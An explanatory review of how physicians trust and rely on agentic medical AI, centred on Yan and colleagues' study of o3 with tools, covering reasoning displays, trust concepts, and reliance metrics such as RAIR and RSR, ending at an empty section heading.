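# Physician trust in agentic medical AI: trusting the reasoning, following the advice, and over-reliance on wrong answers

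## What an agentic medical AI shows a physician

Agentic medical AI is software in which a large language model works on a patient's case and uses outside tools to do things like search clinical guidelines, calculate risk or examine a scan. Many of these systems show the physician some of this work alongside the recommendation. The hope is that a doctor who can inspect the steps will accept good advice and refuse bad advice. Researchers distinguish cognitive trust, a physician's judgement that the system's reasoning is competent and reliable, from behavioural reliance, acting on the recommendation. A doctor may trust the reasoning but decline the advice, or follow the advice after barely glancing at the reasoning. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation.

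Most American physicians now use AI of some kind, though few use it to help with diagnosis. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Of those who answered the question about use, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% two years before. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives the share of physicians who use AI as 81%, but the survey labels that figure "any awareness or use". It adds to the 72% another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The survey asked about tasks rather than kinds of system, so it doesn't show how many of these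 physicians were reading an agentic model's output.

### From a direct answer to a tool call

A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, predicting each from everything before it. In the simplest arrangement, the physician types in a case and the model starts its answer without writing out any work first, though it may add a justification. OpenAI's GPT-4o works this way.

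A reasoning model writes intermediate text before it answers. In that text it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks a result and sometimes abandons an approach that fails. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, puts the length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a reader sees between the question and the answer. If the model has no tools, everything in the trace comes from the case description and the model's training. When such a model writes that a guideline recommends a certain drug, it is working from memory and gives the physician no document to check.

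An agentic model can also look things up, using a list of tools the developer gives it. At any point, the model may write a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs. Generation then pauses while software outside the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text, before the model continues. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the company's Claude models, gives an example in which the model requests a weather forecast for Paris, receives "20°C, sunny", and uses that to write its answer. A request and its result together make up a tool call. The model can reason between calls, so the result of one search may determine the next.

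In medicine, the tools might be a search that returns guideline passages, a calculator that turns a few patient values into a standard score, or a program that enlarges and analyses part of an image. In a review of the field in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between chat systems that answer in a single turn and agents that use tools over several steps. They argue that evaluating an agent has to cover the models, data sources, tools and people together. Tool use adds sources of error, because the model can pick the wrong tool, search with poor terms, or misread a sound result. But the tool's result is the one part of the trace that the model did not write, so it gives the physician a new kind of thing to check.

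### The asthma case

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, compared all three kinds of system on 315 cases with images. Their three physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in most cases. The agentic system was OpenAI's o3, which the researchers used through the ChatGPT website in June 2025. The reasoning model was also o3, but they used it through the API (the interface by which programs call a model) with its tools switched off. The model that answers directly was GPT-4o.

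In the published example, a 24-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after an hour of palpitations. Her pulse is 194 a minute and regular, and her blood pressure is 104/70. Her asthma is poorly controlled despite regular inhaler use. Carotid sinus massage, pressure on the neck that can slow the heart by reflex, has not helped. The question is what to do next, and the reference answer is verapamil, a drug that slows conduction between the upper and lower chambers of the heart.

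The non-agentic model classifies the electrocardiogram (ECG) as a regular, narrow-complex tachycardia, a fast rhythm that typically starts above the heart's lower chambers. Its answer lists the two most likely mechanisms and recommends 6 to 12 mg of intravenous adenosine as the standard first-line treatment. Adenosine usually stops such a rhythm within seconds, but it can also tighten the airways of someone with asthma. A physician who compared the model's reading with the ECG and recalled the usual first-line treatment would find both correct. But the answer fails to mention the patient's asthma, so only a reader who goes back to the history, or still remembers it, will catch the mistake.

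The agentic model takes five steps, and each gives the physician something different to check.

1. It sets out the task. There is little to check here beyond whether the model has understood the question.
2. It reads the ECG and writes that standard first-line therapy is adenosine. The physician can compare the reading with the tracing. So far the agentic model has got exactly as far as the other one did.
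3. It goes back over the history and asks whether adenosine is safe for a patient with poorly controlled asthma. The physician can confirm the asthma in the chart, and can look for anything else in the history that the model has passed over.
4. It searches medical guidelines with a query such as "adenosine safety in asthma SVT" (SVT, supraventricular tachycardia, is the family of rhythms in question). According to Yan and colleagues, the search returns evidence that adenosine is "strictly contraindicated" in patients with hyperreactive airways. The physician can now judge the search terms, open the document and read the passage. The exact wording matters, because a guideline that forbids a drug and a guideline that advises caution lead to different decisions at the bedside.
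5. It cites a 2015 American guideline on SVT, drops adenosine, and recommends 5 to 10 mg of verapamil over at least two minutes with blood pressure monitoring. The physician can check the dose. Verapamil lowers blood pressure, so the physician can also ask whether it suits a patient who is already at 104/70.

The case is decent evidence that tools make a recommendation easier to verify, but weaker evidence that they produced the correction. Yan and colleagues present it as one where the model searched the guidelines and caught a danger that its first answer had missed. But the asthma came up in step 3, before the search had run. Both models had the same history in their input, and a reasoning model without tools could have raised the same doubt. The search did add a document that a doctor can open to check the recommendation.

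The model searched for the risks of adenosine, which it then rejected, but the printed trace contains no search on verapamil, the drug it recommended. The researchers condensed the outputs for print, so the full version may have contained one, but a physician with only the printed steps would have to look up the risks of verapamil themselves.

### Four things that may be on the screen

"The reasoning" a physician sees can be the raw trace, the AI provider's summary of that trace, a log of tool calls, the list of cited sources, or any combination of these.

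The raw trace is the text exactly as the model generated it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used DeepSeek R1 in their experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* because its raw trace is available. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, observed in August 2026 that raw traces are ordinary text that the model has learned to write before its answer, and that they can be long and confusing. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing raw traces to users because they may also contain harmful material or repeat instructions that the developer meant to keep private.

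A provider's summary is a shorter account of the raw trace. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. In ChatGPT, a summariser model also blocks harmful content. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, the model names the capital of France in six words, while the summary takes four sentences and mentions adding a hint of the city's charm. For the asthma patient, a summary might be two lines about checking whether adenosine suits someone with reactive airways. It is a separate question whether the raw trace or the summary is a true record of what produced the answer.

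The log of tool calls lists each tool, what the model sent to it and what came back. For the asthma patient, it would include the search query and the documents returned, including any that the model ignored. The progress notes that some Claude models write between tool calls can look similar to the log. In Anthropic's programming example, the model reports that it has confirmed a fault and is about to edit a file. That report is the model's own description of what a tool returned, so a reader needs the log to see the actual result.

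A physician who sees only the final answer and its cited sources gets the recommendation of verapamil and a reference to the 2015 guideline. The physician does not see the initial choice of adenosine, the doubt about asthma or the search terms.

### What current products display

Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the raw trace. According to the developer guides, OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning through its API, and Anthropic has no setting that returns it. By default, OpenAI's API also omits the summary, and Anthropic's API returns no readable reasoning for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's own apps may work differently. A company that builds a clinical tool on these models therefore has to request a summary if it wants to show physicians any reasoning. Even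 then the summary may be missing: in a developer forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one user reported an o3 response from August 2025 with twelve empty summaries.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, from March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT could show a plan at the start, which the user can correct while the model is still working. In February, MacRumors (2026) described a new full-screen viewer for ChatGPT's deep research mode, which reads many sources and writes a long report. The viewer lists the citations in a side column.

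The evidence on whether ChatGPT still shows its tool calls is less clear. Yan and colleagues write that they chose o3 over newer models such as GPT-5 because the newer models obscure specific tool calls and intermediate steps. An undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Hidden browsing when using reasoning models*, similarly says that only the first web search appears, so the user cannot tell whether later searches took place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from December 2026, explains the choice of models and thinking levels but does not mention tool calls. These sources make it plausible that the GPT-5 models hide some tool calls, but they do not confirm whether the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT now offers do so.

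It also applies to the chat product more than to the underlying models. When a developer supplies the tools, the developer's software has to run each call and return the result, so the developer has a record of every call. A hospital that built its own guideline search on one of these models could show its doctors every query.

Products for clinicians emphasize citations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version of ChatGPT that is free to verified US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Its answers cite each source's title, journal, authors and date, and it can write deep research reports. OpenAI mentions no display of reasoning or tool log on the page, and tells clinicians to verify information independently. OpenEvidence, a medical search service popular with American doctors, also supplies references. According to PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings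 Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians*, even its spoken answers come with a written transcript and the underlying sources. UpToDate, a long-established clinical reference, has an AI layer that reportedly shows a rationale as well as sources, though the report comes from Vera Health, a competitor.

The display that Yan and colleagues tested has largely gone out of use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled o3's removal for 26 August. The researchers describe what they collected from the website as the complete reasoning trace, but based on OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT handles reasoning, it was more likely a summary with the tool calls visible alongside. Doctors still see more in that display than in an answer with a list of references, so findings about trust in o3's visible steps may not apply to products that show only their sources.

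## Cognitive trust: judging the reasoning

A doctor who reads the agentic model's five steps on the asthma patient and concludes that it reasons well has cognitive trust in it, even before deciding anything about verapamil. Medical AI researchers borrowed the idea from studies of trust in office colleagues and in machines such as autopilots, and its meaning changed slightly each time. These differences affect how much weight to give a finding that physicians trusted an AI's reasoning in 84% of cases.

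### From colleagues to machines

*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) reports a survey of 194 managers and professionals about particular colleagues. The paper defines trust as being confident in a colleague's words, actions and decisions and willing to act on them. Cognition-based trust rests on evidence that the colleague is reliable and competent, while affect-based trust rests on an emotional bond and mutual care. The questionnaire statements include, for cognition-based trust, that the colleague's track record gives no reason to doubt their competence and, for affect-based trust, that both people would feel a loss if either were transferred.

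McAllister expected cognition-based trust to depend on how reliably a colleague had worked in the past, the colleague's professional credentials, and whether the two people shared a background. A physician who opens an unfamiliar AI system has little of this information. Benchmark scores are a kind of credential, but they come from other cases, so the physician has to judge the system mainly by the reasoning it shows.

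In the survey, McAllister also asked managers how closely they monitored their colleague and whether they kept a backup plan in case the colleague let them down. The answers matched low cognition-based trust so closely that McAllister could not separate the two statistically and dropped the monitoring questions from the analysis. For these managers, trusting a colleague's competence was much the same as no longer checking the colleague's work. Designers who display an AI's reasoning hope that physicians will trust the system and keep checking it, which is a less common combination.

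The two kinds of trust are also harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature...* (Legood, van der Werff and colleagues, 2022) covers 184 empirical studies. It cites an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.76 between the two, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together exactly. It concludes that the common questionnaires are not fit for purpose, partly because the questions about feeling mostly measure beliefs about the relationship. This evidence is about people at work, but AI studies could have a similar problem. A physician who likes a system's confident, courteous prose may also rate it as more competent.

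Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley applied the division to AI in a 2020 review of experiments. They linked cognitive trust to qualities such as a system's transparency and reliability, and emotional trust to its human-like features. They urged researchers to address the wide variation in how studies measured trust. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2021), Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux found that only 22 of 83 papers with experiments on trust in AI defined the word.

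The most common definition among those 22 comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people who work with automated machinery. It defines trust as an attitude of expecting that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. The asthma patient's doctor might believe that the model checks guidelines, expect it to help and intend to follow its advice, but not give verapamil because a senior colleague objects.

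Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it, such as how often its advice on fast heart rhythms has been right. Process is how it works, such as whether it rechecks the patient's history before recommending a drug. Purpose is what its designers built it for, which for o3 in ChatGPT was general use rather than emergency cardiology.

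Someone who reads a reasoning trace judges the model's process and infers its performance, assuming that a model that reasons this carefully is probably right. Lee and See treat such inferences as a normal part of trust but note that trust with only one basis can be volatile. A doctor who has seen the system work on only one case cannot test the inference.

### Reliance without trust

Trust is a physician's attitude and trustworthiness is a quality of the system, so people can trust a mediocre system or distrust a good one. Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from "trustable" automation, whose abilities a user can gauge. They warn that the best-performing algorithms may be very hard to understand. Visible tool calls might make o3's abilities easier to gauge without making it more accurate.

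Vereschak and colleagues distinguish trust from the belief that someone is trustworthy. In their example, a seriously ill patient may be impressed by a doctor's diplomas and still not trust the doctor. They describe trust as an attitude that requires a person both to be at risk of harm and to expect that things will go well. When little is at stake, they prefer the word "confidence".

Reliance is a behavior. A patient may follow a doctor's advice only because there is no other choice, without trusting it, or may trust the advice but be unable to afford the treatment. A junior doctor alone on a night shift might likewise follow an AI's recommendation without trusting its reasoning.

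Philosophers use a stricter test of trust. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from reliance by whether a failure can be a betrayal or only a disappointment. A doctor who relies on a blood-pressure cuff may be annoyed by a false reading, but it would be odd to feel betrayed unless a colleague had made the reading up.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, applies the distinction to medicine, arguing that people can rely on AI that is reliable but cannot trust it, because AI is not capable of trustworthiness. Hatherley is concerned that trust between patients and clinicians may suffer if patients' care requires them to rely on AI.

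On this view, cognitive trust in an AI is just a belief that it is reliable. This matters little for experiments, since a physician can judge reasoning to be good or bad either way, but it matters more for what the physician is entitled to expect. Unlike a colleague who promises to check for a contraindication, a model that writes the same words takes on no obligation. If the check never happens, the people who supplied the system and chose to use it are responsible.

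### Three physicians and 315 cases

Yan and colleagues measured cognitive trust by asking physicians to compare two reasoning traces for the same case. They started with 4,460 cases from sources including medical licensing examinations, specialty board examinations, textbooks and the image quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An annotator kept a case if the decision required an image and the case suited the study's clinical tasks and had one definitive answer. The AI also had to answer it without refusing or raising a safety concern. Of the 315 cases that remained, 158 asked for a diagnosis, 115 for a treatment and 42 for a laboratory test. About two-fifths of the cases involved heart or skeletal problems.

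In June 2025, agentic o3, o3 without tools and GPT-4o received the same history, images and question, and were asked to name up to five answers. GPT-4o was excluded from the comparison of traces because it did not produce one.

The three physicians came from three separate American healthcare institutions. The researchers assigned cases to them at random and did not tell them which system had produced which trace. The physicians judged the traces on three criteria:

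- **Logical flow:** which reasoning is more coherent and closer to the physician's own way of working through the case.
- **Evidence grounding:** which trace ties its reasoning more accurately to the clinical clues, such as abnormal results or the medical history, without inventing any.
- **Transparency and explainability:** which trace makes it clearer how the model reached its decision.

The physicians then judged overall which model's professional competence they were willing to trust. Separately, they ranked the final answers of all three systems by how willing they were to adopt them. Answers tended to rank higher when the physician had preferred the trace behind them.

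| Type of question | Cases | Agentic trace preferred | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 315 | 265 (84.1%) | 80.1–88.2% |
| Diagnosis | 158 | 125 (79.1%) | 72.8–85.5% |
| Treatment | 115 | 103 (89.6%) | 84.0–95.2% |
| Laboratory test | 42 | 37 (88.1%) | 78.3–97.9% |

The gap between treatment and diagnosis is about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The gap may exist because treatment questions more often have a guideline for the model to find, as the asthma case did, while a diagnosis from an image depends on reading the image correctly. Yan and colleagues do not break down the physicians' reasons by type of question, so this is a guess.

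### What earned trust and what lost it

The researchers used the physicians' notes and the logs of the model's tool calls to identify one main reason for each of the 265 cases in which the physician preferred the agentic trace. The main reason was that the model had searched for and cited medical literature or guidelines in 119 cases (44.9%), pointed to the relevant region of the image in 69 (26.0%), found and corrected a problem with its first idea in 66 (24.9%), and used a clinical calculator in 11 (4.2%).

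These reasons have strikingly little to do with the criteria. The physicians' instructions on evidence concerned clues in the patient's case and did not mention published literature, yet citing literature was the most common reason for trust. Physicians may value a reference they can look up. But the researchers classified the reasons using the tool logs as well as the notes, so some of the classification may reflect what the model did more than what persuaded the physician. They also placed all 265 cases under one of the four behaviours. They recorded no case where the physician found the argument clearer or just agreed with the conclusion, and it is hard to believe that this never happened.

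Self-correction does not require tools, as the asthma case showed, so up to a quarter of the preferences may have come from something o3 could also have done with its tools switched off.

Yan and colleagues do not report how many of the traces contained a calculator call, a search or an enlarged image, so the low figure for calculators doesn't mean that physicians care little about calculations. If only a dozen traces used a calculator, 11 cases would be a high number.

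Yan and colleagues also write that pointing to an image region proved that the model was really interpreting the image, but this goes too far, because a model can enlarge the right part of an X-ray and still misread it. Image errors were among the reasons physicians rejected traces.

Physicians rejected the agentic trace in 50 cases. In 21 of them (42%), the model had repeated searches or criticised its own work without making progress. The physicians found these traces unreliable and slow to read. In 15 (30%), the model had found relevant literature but misapplied it to the patient. In 10 (20%), the text did not match the image, because the model had missed a visual sign or described one that was not there. In the last 4 (8%), the model had left conflicting results from different tools unresolved, such as a calculator result that put the patient at high risk and a guideline that advised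 conservative management.

A reader can spot a circular trace without knowing much about the patient. A physician has to compare the trace with the case to find misapplied literature or a misread image, so those 25 rejections are good evidence that the physicians did some checking. But they don't measure how often the model made such mistakes. If a physician missed a misapplied guideline, the case could be among the 119 in which citing the literature earned trust.

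### What the preference measures

A physician can prefer the better of two traces without trusting either of them with a patient. Yan and colleagues say in their methods that physicians had to choose the superior trace, but in their results that physicians could reject both. The results also define a preference for the agentic trace as judging it "trustworthy/more reliable", which combines a verdict on one trace with a comparison of two. The option to reject both strengthens the comparison, since physicians can have preferred the trace without tools in at most 50 cases. But the researchers don't separately report how often physicians found that trace trustworthy, so the gap in trust between the two systems could be wide or narrow.

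The blinding probably did not hide which trace was which, because physicians could see the tool calls in the agentic trace. Both versions were o3, so tool use was the only thing to conceal. A physician who believed that an AI with access to guidelines must be better could easily recognise the agentic trace and prefer it for that reason. The transparency criterion may also have favoured the agentic trace, because it had more steps to show.

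The two traces also came from different platforms, the one with tools from the ChatGPT website and the one without from OpenAI's API. Yan and colleagues write that the complete step-by-step trace was available only on the website, so by their account the API trace was incomplete. They state that the choice of platform introduced no bias, but they report no test of this. Some of the preference may therefore be for a fuller record of the reasoning rather than for tool use.

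Better reasoning could also explain part of the result. The tools changed the information o3 had while it worked as well as what the physician saw, so the agentic trace may have contained better arguments. Yan and colleagues credit the visible display of tools and contrast it with "black-box reasoning", although the physicians could also read the other model's trace. A study could separate the two explanations by showing some physicians the full agentic trace and others the same trace with the tool calls removed. If physicians still preferred the agentic trace without the tool calls, better reasoning would be the more likely cause.

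Yan and colleagues had three physicians, while the median study reviewed by Vereschak and colleagues had 48 participants. They report one verdict per case and no measure of agreement between the physicians. Their confidence interval of 80.1% to 88.2% treats the 315 verdicts as independent observations, so it allows for chance in the selection of cases but not in the selection of physicians. If each physician judged a third of the cases, two who preferred the agentic trace 95% of the time and one who preferred it 62% of the time would produce almost the same total. A fourth physician could then easily prefer it much less often.

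In 59% of the papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, participants generally had no experience of either the system or the task. Yan and colleagues used doctors and clinical problems, which is a strength that many larger studies lack. But no patient in their cases was waiting for treatment, and a mistaken verdict had no consequences for anyone. By the standard of Vereschak and colleagues, the result therefore measures confidence, or how trustworthy the system seemed, more than trust.

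The study provides strong evidence that these three physicians preferred what they saw of o3 with tools, but weaker evidence that the visible tool calls caused this preference. It does not establish how much the physicians trusted either system.

### When trust in the reasoning would be warranted

Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. It has good resolution when it changes noticeably as the system's ability changes. A physician who trusted every reasoning trace moderately might be well calibrated on average but unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

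The physicians' preferences in the study by Yan and colleagues were a weak guide to whether the agentic o3's answers were correct. The physicians preferred its reasoning trace in 265 of the 315 cases, but another language model, acting as judge, scored its answer as right in only 110 (34.9%). Even if the physicians preferred the trace in all 110 of those cases, the other 155 traces they preferred led to a wrong answer. Knowing that a physician preferred the trace would therefore raise the chance that the answer was right from 35% to 42% at most. This doesn't make the physicians poor judges of reasoning, since they may well have preferred a trace while doubting its answer.

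Trust in a trace is warranted only if it rises and falls with the correctness of the answer from case to case. For that to happen, the trace has to reflect what actually produced the answer. Otherwise, the physician is assessing an account that had little to do with the recommendation. Reasoning that looks sound also has to lead to right answers more often than reasoning that looks poor, and the physician has to be able to tell the two apart in the time available. Logical flow is a doubtful criterion for doing so, because a trace can meet it by resembling the physician's own reasoning. If the physician has overlooked the asthma, a trace that overlooks it too will seem perfectly coherent.

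Appearance can also mislead. Lee and See cite research in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures, and conclude more generally that trust tends to rise when a display gives concrete, consistent and well-organised details. A model can supply such details, such as an enlarged image or a full reference to a guideline, as easily with a wrong answer as with a right one.

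Warranted trust would also need what Lee and See call specificity, which means trusting only the parts of a system that deserve it, and only when they do. A physician might reasonably trust o3 to find a guideline but not to read an ECG. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. That was sensible because the controllers were independent, but the steps of an agentic model are not. Yan and colleagues observed that when the model misread an image, its later reasoning went wrong too. If o3 had misread the rhythm on the asthma patient's ECG, it could still have searched competently, quoted a real guideline accurately and recommended the treatment for a condition she did not have. A physician who doubts the reading of the image should therefore doubt the search that depends on it, even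 if the search looks good.

In a direct test, physicians would rate reasoning traces one at a time, some leading to right answers and some to wrong ones, and researchers would check whether the traces leading to right answers scored higher. Clinical studies seldom compare trust with correctness in any form. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and other health workers using various kinds of AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied at least partly on self-reports, and only 6 used a measure of calibration, such as how often trust was appropriate.

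## Behavioural reliance, and how far trust predicts it

A physician who admires the agentic model's reasoning about the asthma patient still has to decide which drug to inject. Behavioural reliance is clearest when the physician changes a decision after reading the advice. For example, a physician who was about to give adenosine but gave verapamil after reading the model's answer has relied on the model.

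### Agreement, intention and reliance

Another doctor might remember the asthma, choose verapamil, and only then read the same answer from the model. The patient gets the same injection, but this doctor only agreed with the model and would have made the same choice without it. Good doctors and good models often reach the same answer separately, so a study that counts how often final decisions match the AI's advice will overstate reliance.

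Counting every final diagnosis that matches the AI's can substantially overstate reliance. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear disease from images before and after they saw the output of a program that classifies each image by disease. In 801 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis already matched the program's. In the other 499, the clinician switched to the program's diagnosis 395 times (79.2%). Counting all matching final diagnoses would have given a figure of roughly 90%.

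A changed decision isn't perfect evidence of reliance either. In 33 of the assessments, the clinician began with the right diagnosis and the classifier agreed, but the clinician then switched to a wrong one, so they cannot have been adopting the classifier's diagnosis. People sometimes change their minds on a second look, and to measure how often, a study would need a group that reviews the cases twice without AI.

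A physician's stated intention to follow an AI's recommendation is weaker evidence of reliance than a changed decision. A physician who states an intention has not had to give the drug, explain it to a senior colleague or monitor the patient afterwards.

Clinicians can also do more than simply accept or reject an AI's advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) cites earlier research in intensive care, where clinicians often accepted part of an AI's treatment advice, rejected another part, or put off acting. The asthma patient's doctor could take the warning about adenosine seriously and still choose something other than verapamil. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" can't record that response.

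### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, a researcher needs the physician's first answer, the AI's answer, the physician's final answer and the correct answer. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) combined these into two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong.

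$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the physician switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the physician was first wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the physician kept their own right answer}}{\text{cases where the physician was first right and the AI wrong}}$$

A physician who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never looks at the AI has the reverse. Appropriate reliance requires both to be high, so the physician must be able to tell right advice from wrong.

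The invented numbers below show why average accuracy is a poor substitute. They describe one physician and 100 cases.

| Physician's first answer | AI's answer | Cases (invented) | What the physician does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches to the AI's answer in 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer in 3 | 3 |
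| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| **All** | | **100** | | **77** |

The physician starts with 60 right answers and ends with 77. A study that reported only accuracy would record a gain of 17 percentage points. RAIR is 24 out of 30, or 80%, but RSR is 3 out of 10, or 30%. For seven patients, the physician gave up a right answer because of the advice.

The gain also depends on the AI remaining accurate. Suppose the physician keeps the same habits but works with a weaker AI. The AI is right and the physician wrong in 10 cases, and the physician is right and the AI wrong in 30. The physician now starts with 80 right answers and ends with 67. RAIR and RSR are still 80% and 30%, so someone who had measured them with the better AI could have predicted the drop.

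Neither ratio includes cases where the physician and the AI are both wrong from the start. For example, if the asthma patient's doctor already planned to give adenosine and the model without tools recommended it, the advice would discourage the doctor from reconsidering.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) measured both ratios in 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, who classified images of skin lesions with AI advice. RAIR was 10.04%, since the dermatologists replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one in 139 of the 1,384 cases where they could have. RSR was 85.6%, since they kept their own right answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong. They mostly ignored the AI, so they avoided most of its mistakes but missed nearly all of its help, and their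 accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

The ear clinicians behaved very differently. Their study published counts but not the ratios. If each image had one right diagnosis, those counts give a RAIR of 84% or more and an RSR of about 70%. The RSR is less certain because it comes from fewer than 50 cases. Experience may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Among the ear clinicians, professors switched to the classifier's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. Küper and colleagues also found that more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. But the two studies used different AI systems and images, so there is no general figure for how much doctors rely on AI.

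### How three physicians ranked the answers

Yan and colleagues studied an agentic system, but they measured intention to rely rather than actual reliance, by having three physicians rank the final answers in all 315 cases.

| System | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools (agentic) | 154 (48.9%) | 101 (32.1%) | 60 (19.0%) |
| o3 without tools | 101 (32.1%) | 117 (37.1%) | 97 (30.8%) |
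| GPT-4o | 60 (19.0%) | 97 (30.8%) | 158 (50.2%) |

The physicians had to consider whether they would adopt the answer without much cross-checking in the literature, whether they felt confident that it was safe for the patient, and whether it would persuade them to revise a different first judgement. A high rank therefore partly reflects a willingness to skip the checking that visible reasoning is supposed to encourage. The physicians never recorded a first judgement, so nobody could observe whether they changed it. Yan and colleagues call the result "behavioral trust", but it is based only on what physicians expected they would do.

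A ranking also puts one answer first and another last, whether all three are dangerous or all three are excellent. If the three systems were equally appealing, each would come first about a third of the time, which is roughly how often o3 came first without its tools.

The agentic version had a modest advantage over o3, the same model without tools. Yan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.20, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that physicians ranked the agentic answer higher every time. Against GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.38. The advantage over o3 was statistically clear only for treatment questions, where the agentic answer ranked first 60 times and o3's 35 times. For diagnosis the count was 74 to 54, and chance could account for the overall difference in ranks. Yet physicians had preferred the agentic reasoning in 79% of the diagnosis cases, so the tools had a large effect on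 which reasoning they favoured but an uncertain effect on which answer they wanted to use.

### From the trace to the answer

Yan and colleagues also set each physician's verdict on the agentic trace against the rank of the agentic answer in the same case.

| Rank of the agentic answer | Agentic trace preferred (265 cases) | Agentic trace rejected (50 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 153 (57.7%) | 1 (2.0%) |
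| Second | 97 (36.6%) | 4 (8.0%) |
| Last | 15 (5.7%) | 45 (90.0%) |

The Spearman correlation between trust and behavioural reliance is 0.608, which is fairly strong. This statistic measures how closely two rankings agree, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect match.

Most of the link between physicians' preferences for reasoning and for answers comes from the rejected traces. The agentic answer came last in 19% of all cases, but in 90% of those where the physician rejected its trace. A preferred trace is much less informative, raising the chance that the answer came first from 49% to 58%. In the remaining 112 cases, the physician preferred the agentic reasoning but would rather have adopted another system's answer. GPT-4o came first in only 60 cases, so in at least 52 of those 112 the physician chose the answer from o3 without tools, despite having passed over its reasoning.

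Part of this asymmetry comes from how the physicians gave their verdicts. They could reject both traces, so rejection often meant the reasoning was bad, whereas preference meant only that it was better than one competitor's. The agentic answer then had to beat GPT-4o's as well. The prompt also let each system name up to five answers, and a physician could admire one system's reasoning but find another's list more useful.

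There is probably a real difference too. A physician who notices that the model has misread an X-ray has a specific reason to refuse the answer, while one who finds no mistake may still have other reasons, such as doubts about the dose or a better idea of their own. In each of the 45 cases at the bottom right of the table, the agentic answer ranked below GPT-4o's, which came with no reasoning. Physicians seem to rank an answer lower when it comes with bad reasoning than when it comes with none, though those 45 answers may simply have been worse.

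### Why the link may not be causal

The data don't support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that physicians are highly willing to act on the plan once verifiable tool use has established trust. Nobody acted on a plan, and the correlation has several other possible explanations.

The quality of the answer could explain both which reasoning physicians prefer and which answer they rank first. A physician who already knows that the asthma patient should have verapamil will like the trace that arrives at verapamil, and will also rank verapamil first. That physician trusts the reasoning because of the answer, which reverses the proposed order of events. This is more likely because physicians judged the traces partly by which reasoning was closer to their own.

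The same physician also gave both verdicts, and someone who has just praised a trace may rank its answer highly to be consistent. If one of the three physicians was more enthusiastic about the agentic system than the others, that physician would supply many cases with both a preferred trace and a high rank. This would create a correlation across the whole set even if neither verdict influenced the other.

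An experiment could separate these explanations by fixing the answer and varying the reasoning. Physicians would first record their own decision. Half would then see verapamil recommended with the guideline search, and half would see the same recommendation with a vaguer trace. If more of the physicians who saw the search switched to verapamil, the reasoning would have caused the difference.

### Trust ratings beside accept-or-reject decisions

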